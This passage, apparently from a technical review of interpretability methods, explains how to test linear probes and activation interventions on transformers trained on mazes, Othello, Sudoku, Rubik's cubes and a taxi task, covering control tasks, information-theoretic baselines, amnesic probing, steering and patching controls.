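A network can learn this from the training data. Every connection joins two neighbouring cells, and so does every step of a correct path. The order of the adjacency list is random, but over millions of mazes the cell (2,3) appears in connections with only four other cells. hallway had to predict the cell after each arrow, so learning which cells are neighbours directly improved its predictions. jirpy could learn this from the paths.

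The spatial structure in the embeddings reflects the grid that all the mazes share. A cell's embedding is the same in every prompt, so it contains nothing about where the walls are in the current maze. In hallway, the embeddings reflected the grid, but the probes found no clear maze in the activations. Spatial structure in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence for a model of the maze. It may even contribute to errors. tilmanr and colleagues linked it to routes that jump over walls, since a network that relies on closeness alone will treat a neighbour behind a wall as a possible next step.

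### Readable mazes and routes through walls

If jirpy stored the maze accurately and always followed it, its routes would not cross walls. The results below are from tests on 256 mazes of each kind.

| Network and test mazes | Reached the target | Crossed no wall | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| jirpy, 6×6 depth-first | 99.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| hallway, 6×6 depth-first | 94.5% | 37.5% | 24.2% |
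| jirpy, 7×7 depth-first | 98.4% | 29.7% | 29.3% |

On the 6×6 mazes, jirpy failed to reach the target in only two of 256 routes but crossed a wall in 41, so at least 39 routes ended on the target after an illegal move. Ivanitskiy and colleagues observed that invalid routes often ended with the target followed by the closing marker, as if the network had added the target simply because it had to come last. On the 7×7 mazes, which were larger than the densely connected areas in its training mazes, jirpy reached the target almost as often, but more than two thirds of its routes crossed a wall.

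Many of jirpy's errors begin at the first step. In single-step tests on 6×6 depth-first mazes, it predicted the correct first step away from the origin 86.7% of the time. Given a correct partial path, it predicted a later step correctly 99.2% of the time. The first step is harder because several directions may be open and only one leads to the target, while later steps often just continue along a corridor. A stored list of connections helps with the first step only if the network can also compute which direction leads to the target.

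A route that crosses a wall needs a different explanation from one that takes the wrong open direction. In a network with a readable maze, there are at least two possibilities. The stored maze could wrongly have an opening there, or it could be right and the later layers could fail to use it. Researchers could distinguish between these by checking whether the probes predict a wall or an opening at each wall that a route crosses. If they usually predict an opening, the mistakes follow from the stored maze, which would support the view that the network uses it. If they usually predict a wall, the readable maze has little control over the route. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the 84.0% is compatible with both explanations.

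### Readability and performance during training

The strongest sign in the 2023 study that the readable maze might matter comes from changes during training. The researchers saved copies of both networks at different stages and trained new probes on each copy. In jirpy, maze-solving improved most sharply during the periods when the maze became more readable. The researchers compare this to *grokking*, a sudden improvement on unseen examples that others have linked to the formation of structured internal representations. The probes on hallway never recovered a clear maze.

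One would expect this pattern if jirpy had come to rely on the stored maze, but it could also arise without that reliance. Training might improve the attention heads that match up the cells of each connection. Better matching would help the network choose its steps and also leave clearer traces for a probe at the path marker, even if no later layer used those traces. Copies of one network saved during training are also weaker evidence than the same number of separate networks, because almost everything in a network changes together as it learns.

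Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the training curves only "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representations play a causal role, and their poster lists that role as an open question. A year later Spies and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, wrote that earlier attempts to intervene along the directions found by linear probes had failed. Nobody had isolated a feature of the maze that changed the network's behaviour in the expected way. The networks may still have used their representations of the maze, since a probe's direction may capture only part of the pattern that later layers use.

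## Checking what a successful probe shows

A probe can clearly beat a fixed guess without finding anything the network uses. The probe may have learned to compute the answer itself, or the answer may have been just as easy to read from the prompt. The probe may also respond to something that usually accompanies the target, or to information that later layers ignore. Researchers have developed different checks for each of these problems.

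### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is trained on examples, so a flexible one may learn to compute a fact that the activations contain only in raw form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this danger with a second task that has the same form but meaningless answers. Their main example is predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the *control task*, they give every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" happens to get the tag for verbs, it counts as a verb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

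selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can fit almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

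Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise. A claim that a maze is "most readable" at a particular layer could be wrong for the same reason.

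A control task for mazes has to give random labels to something that recurs, such as pairs of adjacent cells. Whole mazes almost never recur, so no probe could predict a random label for a new one, and every probe would look selective. Suppose a probe at each semicolon predicts whether the connection just before it lies on the correct route. Some pairs lie on routes more often than others, so the probe could do fairly well by memorising which pairs those are. A suitable control would give each of the 60 adjacent pairs in a 6×6 grid a random yes or no. Even a linear probe might learn these labels, because it can fit any labels if the 60 pairs have linearly independent activation vectors, which is possible in jirpy's 256 dimensions.

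A probe that predicts the distance to the goal from a maze path could succeed just by tracking the step number, because the distance usually shrinks with every step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and success is more common for states early in the chain. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, on average by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A maze probe for distance would need the same control.

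Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. If the assumption were true, a probe should be able to learn random labels from any activations. The maze example shows why the assumption may not hold. A linear probe can fit random labels for pairs of cells only if the network already gives the pairs sufficiently distinct activations, so the probe's success also depends on the network.

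In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov avoid random labels and instead measure how compactly one could transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples gets a worse score, even if it ends up just as accurate.

### When the prompt already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it". They treat probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a target T:

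I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between R and T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the target and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. In a 6×6 maze without loops, 35 of the 60 neighbouring pairs connect, so H(T) is about 0.98 bits when the target is whether a randomly chosen pair connects. A probe's errors give a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

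The same theory creates a serious problem for probing. A network computes its activations from the prompt, and computation cannot add information, so the activations cannot contain more information about the maze than the prompt, which contains all of it. If no two prompts lead to identical activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, no information is lost either. The activations of a network with random weights then contain exactly as much information about the maze as jirpy's do. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence, doubt that probing is well grounded, and call for a more formal definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

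They also propose comparing the activations with a reduced version of themselves, c(R), from which the researcher has removed some of the information. The difference is the *gain*:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Suppose that the target is the first cell of a connection, R is the activation vector at the semicolon after the connection, and c(R) keeps only the identity of the second cell. If the second cell is in the interior of the grid, it has four neighbours. If all four are equally likely to be the first cell, knowing the second cell leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the first, and activations that identify the first cell have a gain of 2 bits. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments on language, the gain was often small. When they compared the activations of the language model BERT with a control that ignored context, BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven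 languages.

This did not settle the dispute with Hewitt and Liang. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. But they also show that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe, apart from irrelevant terms, and lead to very similar choices in practice. Under either criterion, a probe's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with a baseline.

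An obvious baseline for mazes is the same type of probe trained on the raw prompt. A weighted sum of the tokens cannot detect a particular connection in every shuffled list, but it can still beat a fixed guess because each cell occurs in the adjacency list once for every connection it has. In the 3×3 corridor from the first section, the corners (0,2) and (2,0) each occur twice. A corner has only two possible connections, so both must be open, and the counts alone determine four of the maze's eight connections. An attention head that averages over the list would pass these counts on without matching up any cells. A maze probe should therefore beat a readout of the cell counts as well as the best fixed guess.

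A second baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. It shows what a probe can extract from how the architecture alone mixes tokens. Research on the Manhattan model includes such a comparison.

In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a raw-text baseline outperformed the probe. The study described small branching graphs with rewards to the language model Gemma-4-31B-it, which had to choose one of two branches. Sion then used a probe to identify the state two steps along the branch the model had not chosen. The probe was scored on pairs of related graphs, and a pair counted only if the probe was right about both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, about the rate expected from random guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any paths, succeeded on 19.5%. A probe score of 15% would therefore have been well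 above chance but still below the baseline.

### When the probe reads something correlated with the target

Sion first chose the final state of the unchosen branch as the probe's target. In all 300 pilot graphs, this state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it just by detecting the lowest number. No improvement to the probe could have fixed this flaw. Sion discovered it before measuring any activations and changed the target.

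Maze datasets can contain similar shortcuts. Depth-first mazes tend to have long corridors, and a probe trained on them may learn to infer one connection from others nearby, so it should also be tested on mazes generated by a different method. No maze layout should appear in both the training and test sets. Each maze has many possible prompts, so a random split of prompts could put the same maze in both. Sion kept all 16 variants of each graph in the same set. Some of the study's auxiliary probes were right 80% to 93% of the time on their training graphs but only 24% to 31% on new ones.

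Matched pairs, such as the two spiral mazes, give a more precise test. A probe that reads only cell counts must give the same answer for both mazes, so it will be right about connection ab in exactly one of them. On a test set of such pairs, accuracy clearly above 50% requires information about which cells occur together. Sion used the same reasoning in a follow-up experiment, which varied the unchosen branch while keeping the model's choice and the probe's information about the candidate answers identical. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above 50%.

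A harder case is a target that follows from the prompt by a series of steps, such as a traveller's position after several moves. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe works out the position. Jin and Rinard found a way to test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot through a grid world. The training text included examples of the robot's world before and after each program ran, but not the states in between. A probe could still predict facts about those states, such as the direction the robot was facing, from the model's activations.

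To find out where this ability came from, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. They left the programs and the language model as they were, calculated the states the robot would pass through under the new meanings, and trained a new probe to predict those states from the same activations. If the activations contained only the list of instructions and the probe was executing them, the new probe should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the original probe learned the old ones. The new probe did clearly worse. Jin and Rinard concluded that the language model itself had learned something about the original meanings.

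This test works only if the new meanings are chosen carefully. Suppose the robot always starts facing north, and "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In every intermediate direction, east and west are then swapped, while north and south stay the same. A new probe could read the original direction from the activations and swap the labels, so it would do just as well even if the language model had computed the original directions. Swapping a turn with a forward move would avoid this problem. The new task must also be about as difficult as the old one, or a lower score could reflect the difference in difficulty. The method would suit the taxi task, where each position depends on a series of turns. It is less useful for checking whether a maze contains a given connection, since the prompt lists connections directly.

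### When the network does not use the information

A probe can pass all these checks and still decode information that does not affect the output. Sion cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model does not need for its task. A maze version of this experiment could put a randomly chosen colour at the start of each prompt. If a probe could decode the colour at the path marker, the network would have carried it there even though the colour is irrelevant to the route.

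Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to test whether a network uses what a probe finds. They remove the information from the activations and measure how the network's output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the basic step for a probe with direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h is the original activation vector, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w, and h̃ is what remains after removing the part of h that lies along w. The wall probe in the previous section had the direction (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), and its dot product with the activations (2, −1, 0.5) was 1.0. For this probe, ‖w‖² is 0.29. Subtracting 1.0 / 0.29 ≈ 3.45 times the direction leaves about (0.97, −0.31, −0.88), whose dot product with the probe is zero. A second probe may still find the same fact along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues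 repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction.

In the same example, removing the direction sets the dot product to zero. The wall probe predicts a wall only when the dot product is above 0.5, so it would then predict an opening in every maze. If later layers read the direction in the same way, this edit would open a passage in the stored maze instead of deleting the information about the wall. Replacing the dot product with its average over many mazes would reduce this problem.

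If removing a probe's direction harms the output, the direction probably matters, but the edit may also have damaged other information. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may still use the information even if the output stays the same, because it may have another copy. Another copy is likely in mazes, because when researchers erase a connection at the path marker, the rest of the prompt still contains it. A more informative test would erase one connection and check whether the output gets worse only for mazes whose route uses it.

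The effect of a probe's direction may also come from only some of its parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False". They used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, from a large learned set. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

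| Removed from the activations | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

This probe did find a direction that affects behaviour, despite the paper's title, but its weights alone were not enough to identify the important features. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how strongly each feature was active, a set of 16 features flipped 17.6% of the answers. The study covers one main probe in one layer of one model, and nearly all the flips it classified went from "True" to "False". If maze probes also mix features that the network uses with others that merely accompany them, this could be one reason early interventions along the probes' directions failed.

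### Why a network may store more than it needs

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) offers an explanation for surplus information in a system simple enough to analyse exactly. The researchers trained small transformers with one or two layers on random walks across a grid. Each walk starts at the origin and must reach a given endpoint after 20 steps. The network receives up to eight moves (left, right, up or down) and predicts the next one. As in the taxi task, the input never includes the position.

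One version of the grid has obstacles at (−3,0), (−1,0), (1,0) and (3,0), so from (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0) the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability. Predicting the next move doesn't require distinguishing these three positions. They differ only in what happens later, because the walk has to end at the origin. But in the trained transformers, the activations after the first attention step still distinguished between them.

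The researchers traced this to the attention head, which averages a short code for each move so far, giving all the moves nearly equal weight. The codes for left and right point in opposite directions, and so do those for up and down. After the moves right, right, up and left, the walker is at (1,1), and the average of the four moves is (0.25, 0.25), which is its position divided by the number of steps. This average and a signal for the number of steps together identify where the walker is. The activations at this point contain little else, since a linear function of the two averaged coordinates and the logarithm of the step count accounted for 86% to 99% of their variation.

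The feed-forward network then turns this information into probabilities for the next move. Networks trained with different endpoints and obstacles had similar activations before this step and much less similar ones after it. The researchers conclude that transformers keep the extra detail because attention recovers position easily, whatever the task. They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which process one move at a time and carry information forward in a single hidden state. These predicted equally well, and linear probes could read the position from them too, but the position was mixed with other information instead of being represented at a separate stage.

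Position is useful to these transformers because the next move's probabilities depend on it at most places on the grid. To predict that move, they don't need to distinguish between places where the probabilities are the same. But if averaging the moves is enough to produce a position, a probe can find that position whether or not later layers need all of it. A taxi model could similarly get a rough estimate of the taxi's displacement by averaging compass directions, without any information about streets. Evidence for a street map has to include something this average can't supply, such as which intersection a particular turn leads to.

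### When a probe fails

A low probe score is also easy to misread. In Sion's experiment, later diagnostics showed that the probe could not reliably recover some labels printed in the prompt. Its failure on the unchosen branch was therefore not evidence that the model had failed to represent that branch. Before a probe's failure can be evidence that a representation is missing, the probe needs a positive control, which is a test on a fact that the activations are known to contain.

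Researchers may also have trained the probe to predict the wrong facts. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* shows how much the choice of facts can matter. Its Sudoku transformer filled in 97.5% of new puzzles without a mistake. The researchers used three sets of linear probes on the token that marks the end of the clues.

| Probes | Question | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
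| 81, one per cell | Which digit is in this cell? | About 80% |
| 729, one per cell and digit | Could this digit go in this cell? | 100% for a cell's full set of digits |
| 243, one per digit and row, column or box | Does this row, column or box already contain this digit? | 100% |

The first set alone might have suggested that the network had an incomplete record of the board. Each answer to the second question follows from three answers to the third, because a digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. The geometry of the probes supports this connection. If each probe in the second set were the sum of three equally strong, unrelated directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box, then two probes for the same digit would have a similarity of 1/3 when their cells share one of these and 2/3 when they share two. The measured averages were about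 0.33 and 0.65.

The perfect scores are less impressive because each clue is a single token that names a row, a column and a digit. A weighted sum of the raw tokens can determine whether row 3 contains a 5 by counting the nine possible tokens that place a 5 in that row. At this point in the puzzle, the row information would fail the test that Li and colleagues set for a *learned* world model. But the same kind of sum could also identify the digit in any filled cell, and that information became harder to read inside the network, so the probes do show which facts the network keeps in an accessible form.

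The researchers also tested whether the network uses these facts. On 300 boards where the network was about to place a particular digit in a particular cell, they edited the activations along three probe directions to make the digit appear to be already present in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the edit reduced the average logit of the planned move from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the network's first choice in more than 99% of cases. The new choice was a valid move on the original board 73% of the time, so the edit had not simply disrupted the computation. However, the logit also fell by 14.0 when the researchers edited the earliest layer, although they found that this representation of the board appears only at layer 4. Some of the effect may therefore have another cause. Equally large edits along random directions would help show how much.

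A probe for the right fact can fail because of its threshold. When the researchers applied their row, column and box probes to later stages of a puzzle without retraining them, accuracy fell towards zero. But the probes still ranked cases almost perfectly, giving higher values to digits that were present. The thresholds had been set on boards with few digits and didn't suit fuller ones. A maze probe trained on sparse mazes could fail on dense ones for the same reason, even if the network stored both kinds of maze equally well.

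### A checklist for reading a probing result

The first five points apply to a probe that succeeds, the sixth to one that fails, and the last to any claim about use.

1. The probe is simple, and it does much worse on random labels for things that recur, such as pairs of cells or step numbers.
2. It beats the best fixed guess, a readout of the raw prompt and the same probe on an untrained network.
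3. No layout occurs in both the training and test sets, and the test includes mazes that differ only in the fact in question.
4. If the target follows from a series of moves, a new probe does worse when the moves change their meaning.
5. The researchers report every layer they probed, and the result holds across several training runs and data splits.
6. A probe that fails has succeeded on a fact known to be in the activations, and the researchers have tried other thresholds and other ways of dividing up the world state.
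7. Any claim that the network uses the information rests on an intervention, with edits along random directions for comparison.

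## Choosing an intervention and its controls

If a network uses its stored maze, changing that maze without changing the prompt should produce a route that fits the changed maze. In the two spiral mazes from the earlier example, cell a is in the top left corner and c is in the centre, with b to the right of a and d below a. The route from a to c starts with a step to b in Maze 1 and a step to d in Maze 2. Suppose a researcher gives the network Maze 1 and edits its activations so that the stored connections become those of Maze 2. If the network uses the stored connections, its first step should change from b to d. If the first step is still b, either the network does not use the stored maze or the edit did not fully replace it.

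### Editing the board in an Othello network

This kind of test became well known through research on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of the squares played. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained with one of the four possible opening moves excluded.

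The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, non-linear probes of the same kind were wrong about 25% of the time, so the low error on the trained network was not due to the probes alone.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one stored disc. They used gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights, to adjust the activations instead:

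x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. They made this edit after layer 4, ran the next layer, edited its output, and repeated this through the last layer.

Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board has N legal moves, the score compares them with the network's N most probable moves and counts the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each wrong move counts twice, so 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. Another 1,000 boards could not occur in any legal game, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them from games that contained them. On those boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

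A powerful editing method can succeed by finding strange activations, so a simpler edit would be more convincing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found one in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. It uses the linear probes mentioned earlier, which predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that predict whether a disc is black or white. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. They also tried erasing discs already on the board.

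| Edit | Average errors after changing a disc's owner | Average errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with a non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit worked at least as well for changed discs and better for erased ones.

### Four kinds of intervention

The Othello edits are a form of steering. Researchers also use ablation, activation patching and edits to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and success means something different for each method.

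| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a successful result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component or direction, or replaces it with an average | The network needs it for the behaviour | Whether the network lost the stored state or suffered general damage |
| Activation patching | Inserts activations recorded on another input | They carry a difference between the inputs that affects the output | Which difference, if there are several |
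| Steering | Subtracts the direction for one state and adds that for another | The new direction can make the network act on the new state | Whether the network depends on this direction in ordinary runs |
| Setting an SAE feature | Gives one learned feature a chosen value | That feature can change the behaviour | Whether other features carry the same fact |

Barez and colleagues define measures of *necessity* and *sufficiency*. If M is a measure of performance and S is the part of the network under study,

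necessity = 1 − M(with S ablated) / M(normal)

sufficiency = M(with everything except S replaced) / M(normal)

Suppose a maze network chooses the correct next cell 96% of the time, but only 24% of the time after an ablation. The necessity score is 1 − 0.24/0.96 = 0.75. If random guessing would also be right 24% of the time, the ablation has removed all of the network's skill, even though the score is below 1. A report should therefore give the chance level along with the score.

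Ablation is a blunt test of a stored maze. Replacing a vector with its average over many mazes puts the network in a state that may correspond to no particular maze, and the theory rarely predicts which route should follow. Patching gives a sharper prediction. A researcher could run a network on both spiral mazes, with the rest of the prompt identical, and insert activations from the Maze 2 run into the Maze 1 run. Let M be the logit for d minus the logit for b. The standard measure of recovery is

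(M(patched) − M(Maze 1)) / (M(Maze 2) − M(Maze 1))

If M is −4 for Maze 1, 4 for Maze 2 and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%. The patched activations then carry most of the difference between the mazes that affects the first step. If the prompts also had different goals, information about the goal could produce the same result.

Steering does not require a second run. To replace a stored state X with a state T, a researcher computes

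h ← h + αu_T − βu_X

where h is the activation vector, u_T and u_X are the directions for the two states, and α and β are strengths. This is weaker than a test of sufficiency in the strict sense, because the rest of the network continues to work normally and may supply the goal, the rules and much else.

Setting an SAE feature works similarly. If the feature has direction d and current value z, changing it to a new value a means adding (a − z)d to the activations. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which facts to look for, but has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Spies and colleagues used this method to switch features for maze connections on and off.

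### Choosing the layer and token

An edit has to change the stored state before later layers use it. If a researcher edited a connection at its semicolon after an attention head had already copied the information to the path, a probe at the semicolon would show the new maze, but the network would still use the old one. If the edit comes too early, the network may not have finished computing the state and may overwrite the change.

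The layer that is best for reading a state can be a poor place to edit it. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position most accurately at layer 18 of their 48-layer Manhattan model, but when they tried the same edit at a range of layers, it worked best at layer 11.

Edits to the Othello network worked better at several layers than at one. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at layer 5, and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted once they repeated the edit at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. One explanation they suggested is that the network repairs its own computations.

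Editing more layers helps the new state persist, but it makes the result harder to interpret. An edit close to the output might directly raise the score of a move, without any later layer computing that move from the new state. Leaving the final layers unedited is therefore safer, as is reporting how the result depends on where the edits stop.

### Choosing the direction and strength

A direction that is good for reading a fact may be bad for changing it. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is 1 if a connection exists and 0 if not, and n is something unrelated, such as a signal for the traveller's row. A linear probe can find s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). To change s from 0 to 1, a researcher might add half of this direction:

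(n, n) → (n + 0.5, n − 0.5)

The probe's output is now 1, but the second coordinate has changed too, so the edit has also altered the signal for the row. The alternative is to add the *difference of means*, which is the average activation when the connection exists minus the average when it does not. If n has the same average in both groups, this direction is (1, 0), and adding it gives (n + 1, n), the vector the network would have had if the connection existed.

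If connections are more common in the upper rows of the training mazes, n will have different averages in the two groups, and the difference-of-means direction will include part of the row signal. Researchers can reduce this problem by balancing the examples.

Differences of means worked much better than probe directions in Manhattan. To test the stored position, Beckmann and colleagues picked pairs of intersections that were both one move from the destination but required different moves. They replaced one intersection with the other in the activations and checked the taxi's next move. On 200 test cases, differences of means produced the correct move 93.0% of the time, while probe directions produced it at most 59.0% of the time at any layer tested. This may help explain why early interventions along probe directions failed in maze networks, even though Nanda and colleagues succeeded with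 probe directions in Othello.

An edit that is too weak doesn't override the old state, and one that is too strong can push the activations far from their normal range. Beckmann and colleagues tried 25 combinations of α and β on the same 200 cases. Success was 76.5% when both were 1 and 93.0% when both were 1.5. It fell to 49.0% when they added the new position with strength 1 and subtracted the old one with strength 3. But 17 of the 25 combinations succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the result did not depend on one exact setting. A success rate that was high at only one strength would be much less convincing, especially if the researchers chose that strength using the same cases on which they reported the result.

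### Test cases that separate the old state from the new

An edit is a weak test if the correct move is the same in the old and new states. For example, opening a passage in a distant corner of a maze often doesn't change the route, and in that case a network unaffected by the edit will appear to pass. The Othello tests have a mild form of this problem, because changing one disc leaves many of the legal moves unchanged.

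In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. The prompt gives the colours of a scrambled cube, and the network then writes moves without seeing how each one changes the colours. To test whether the network tracks the cube, the researchers replaced its current state S with another state T. An edit succeeded if the network's top choice was a good move for T. They chose states that were the same number of moves from being solved but had no good next move in common, so that a good move for S could not count as a success.

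The 2×2×2 cube has 24 coloured squares, and linear probes supplied a direction for each possible colour of each square. If v_i is the direction for the current colour of square i and w_i is the direction for its new colour, the edit is

h ← h − Σ ((h · v_i) / ‖v_i‖²) v_i + Σ α_i w_i

The first sum is meant to remove the old colours, and the second adds the new ones. The removal is exact only if the directions v_i are orthogonal. If two of them were identical, the formula would subtract the same part of h twice, reversing it instead of removing it. After each edit, the researchers restored h to its original length. They also raised each α_i until the probe scored the new colour highest by a fixed margin, so that the edits had comparable effects on the probe's output.

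Gupta and colleagues compared networks trained only to predict moves with two kinds that had also learned to predict the colours after each move. One kind learned the colours first, and the other learned colours and moves together. Both kinds responded to the edits more often than the networks trained only on moves, for both sizes of cube. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks trained on colours rely more on their stored cube. But the probes were also more accurate on these networks, so the edits may have worked more often because the probes gave better directions for editing.

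The networks trained explicitly to predict colours also solved more cubes. Gupta and colleagues counted a 3×3×3 cube as solved if the network took at most three moves more than the optimum. After training on the same solutions, networks trained only on moves solved 14.7% of cubes, while those trained on moves and colours together solved 25.7%. Further training that rewarded solved cubes increased these figures to 16.9% and 29.6%. This fits the view that a better internal model of the cube helps the network choose moves, but learning to predict colours may also have improved other parts of the computation.

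### Measuring success

The measure of success should count outputs that fit the new state, not every change in the output. Scoring only the model's top choice is easy to understand but can miss partial effects. If an edit raises the probability of the right move from 1% to 40% while the old move stays at 45%, the top choice does not change. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability shifted to good moves for the new cube.

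The edit's effects on other behaviours also matter. Barez and colleagues define *specificity* as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. Suppose that removing a connection lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points in mazes whose route uses it, and by 10 points in each of two other groups of mazes, whose routes do not use it. The specificity is 60/80, or 75%. If the edit lowered accuracy by 60 points in all three groups, the specificity would be only 33%, which would suggest general damage.

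### Controls

The simplest control is to run the same test cases without an edit. In the Manhattan test, the unedited network chose the move that suited the new position in 0.0% of cases, so every success had to come from the edit. This control matters even more for the Othello score, because 0.12 errors after editing is hard to interpret without knowing that the unedited network made 2.68.

A second control adds a random direction of the same size as the real edit. If this changes the output just as often, the network is probably reacting to the disturbance itself. But in a large residual stream, a random direction can be a weak control. The Manhattan model's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of them contain 90% of the variation between the directions for different intersections. On average, only about 15% of a random direction's squared length lies in those 244 dimensions, and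 the rest may have little to do with position.

Adding the direction for a wrong state is a harder test, because the network normally processes signals of that kind. When Beckmann and colleagues added directions for random intersections, the taxi made the expected move in 8.0% of cases. Random choice among the nine possible outputs (eight moves and a token to end the ride) would succeed 11% of the time. The direction for the right intersection produced the expected move in 93.0% of cases, which shows that the effect depends on which intersection's direction they add.

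A further check is whether each wrong state produces its own appropriate move. If adding the direction for intersection W makes the taxi behave as if it were at W, a test that was expected to fail has succeeded. The last control is to repeat all of these comparisons over a range of strengths. A comparison at only one strength could mislead, because a real edit and a random one may both have no effect when weak and both disrupt the output when strong.

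### A stored board or many local rules

Successful edits show that the Othello network's stored board affects its choice of move, but researchers still disagree about how the network computes that choice. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the legal moves became readable before the board did, the reverse of what they had expected. This order became more common towards the end of the game. They also found it when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

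They suggested that simpler rules might be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. But editing the board still worked in these positions, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network may therefore have several ways of finding legal moves, or it may start with simple rules and refine the result using the board.

In 2024, jylin04, Adam Karvonen and colleagues argued more strongly for local rules. They found what they reported as many independent rules in the Othello network, each covering a small part of the board, and their best guess was that the network relied on these rules. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

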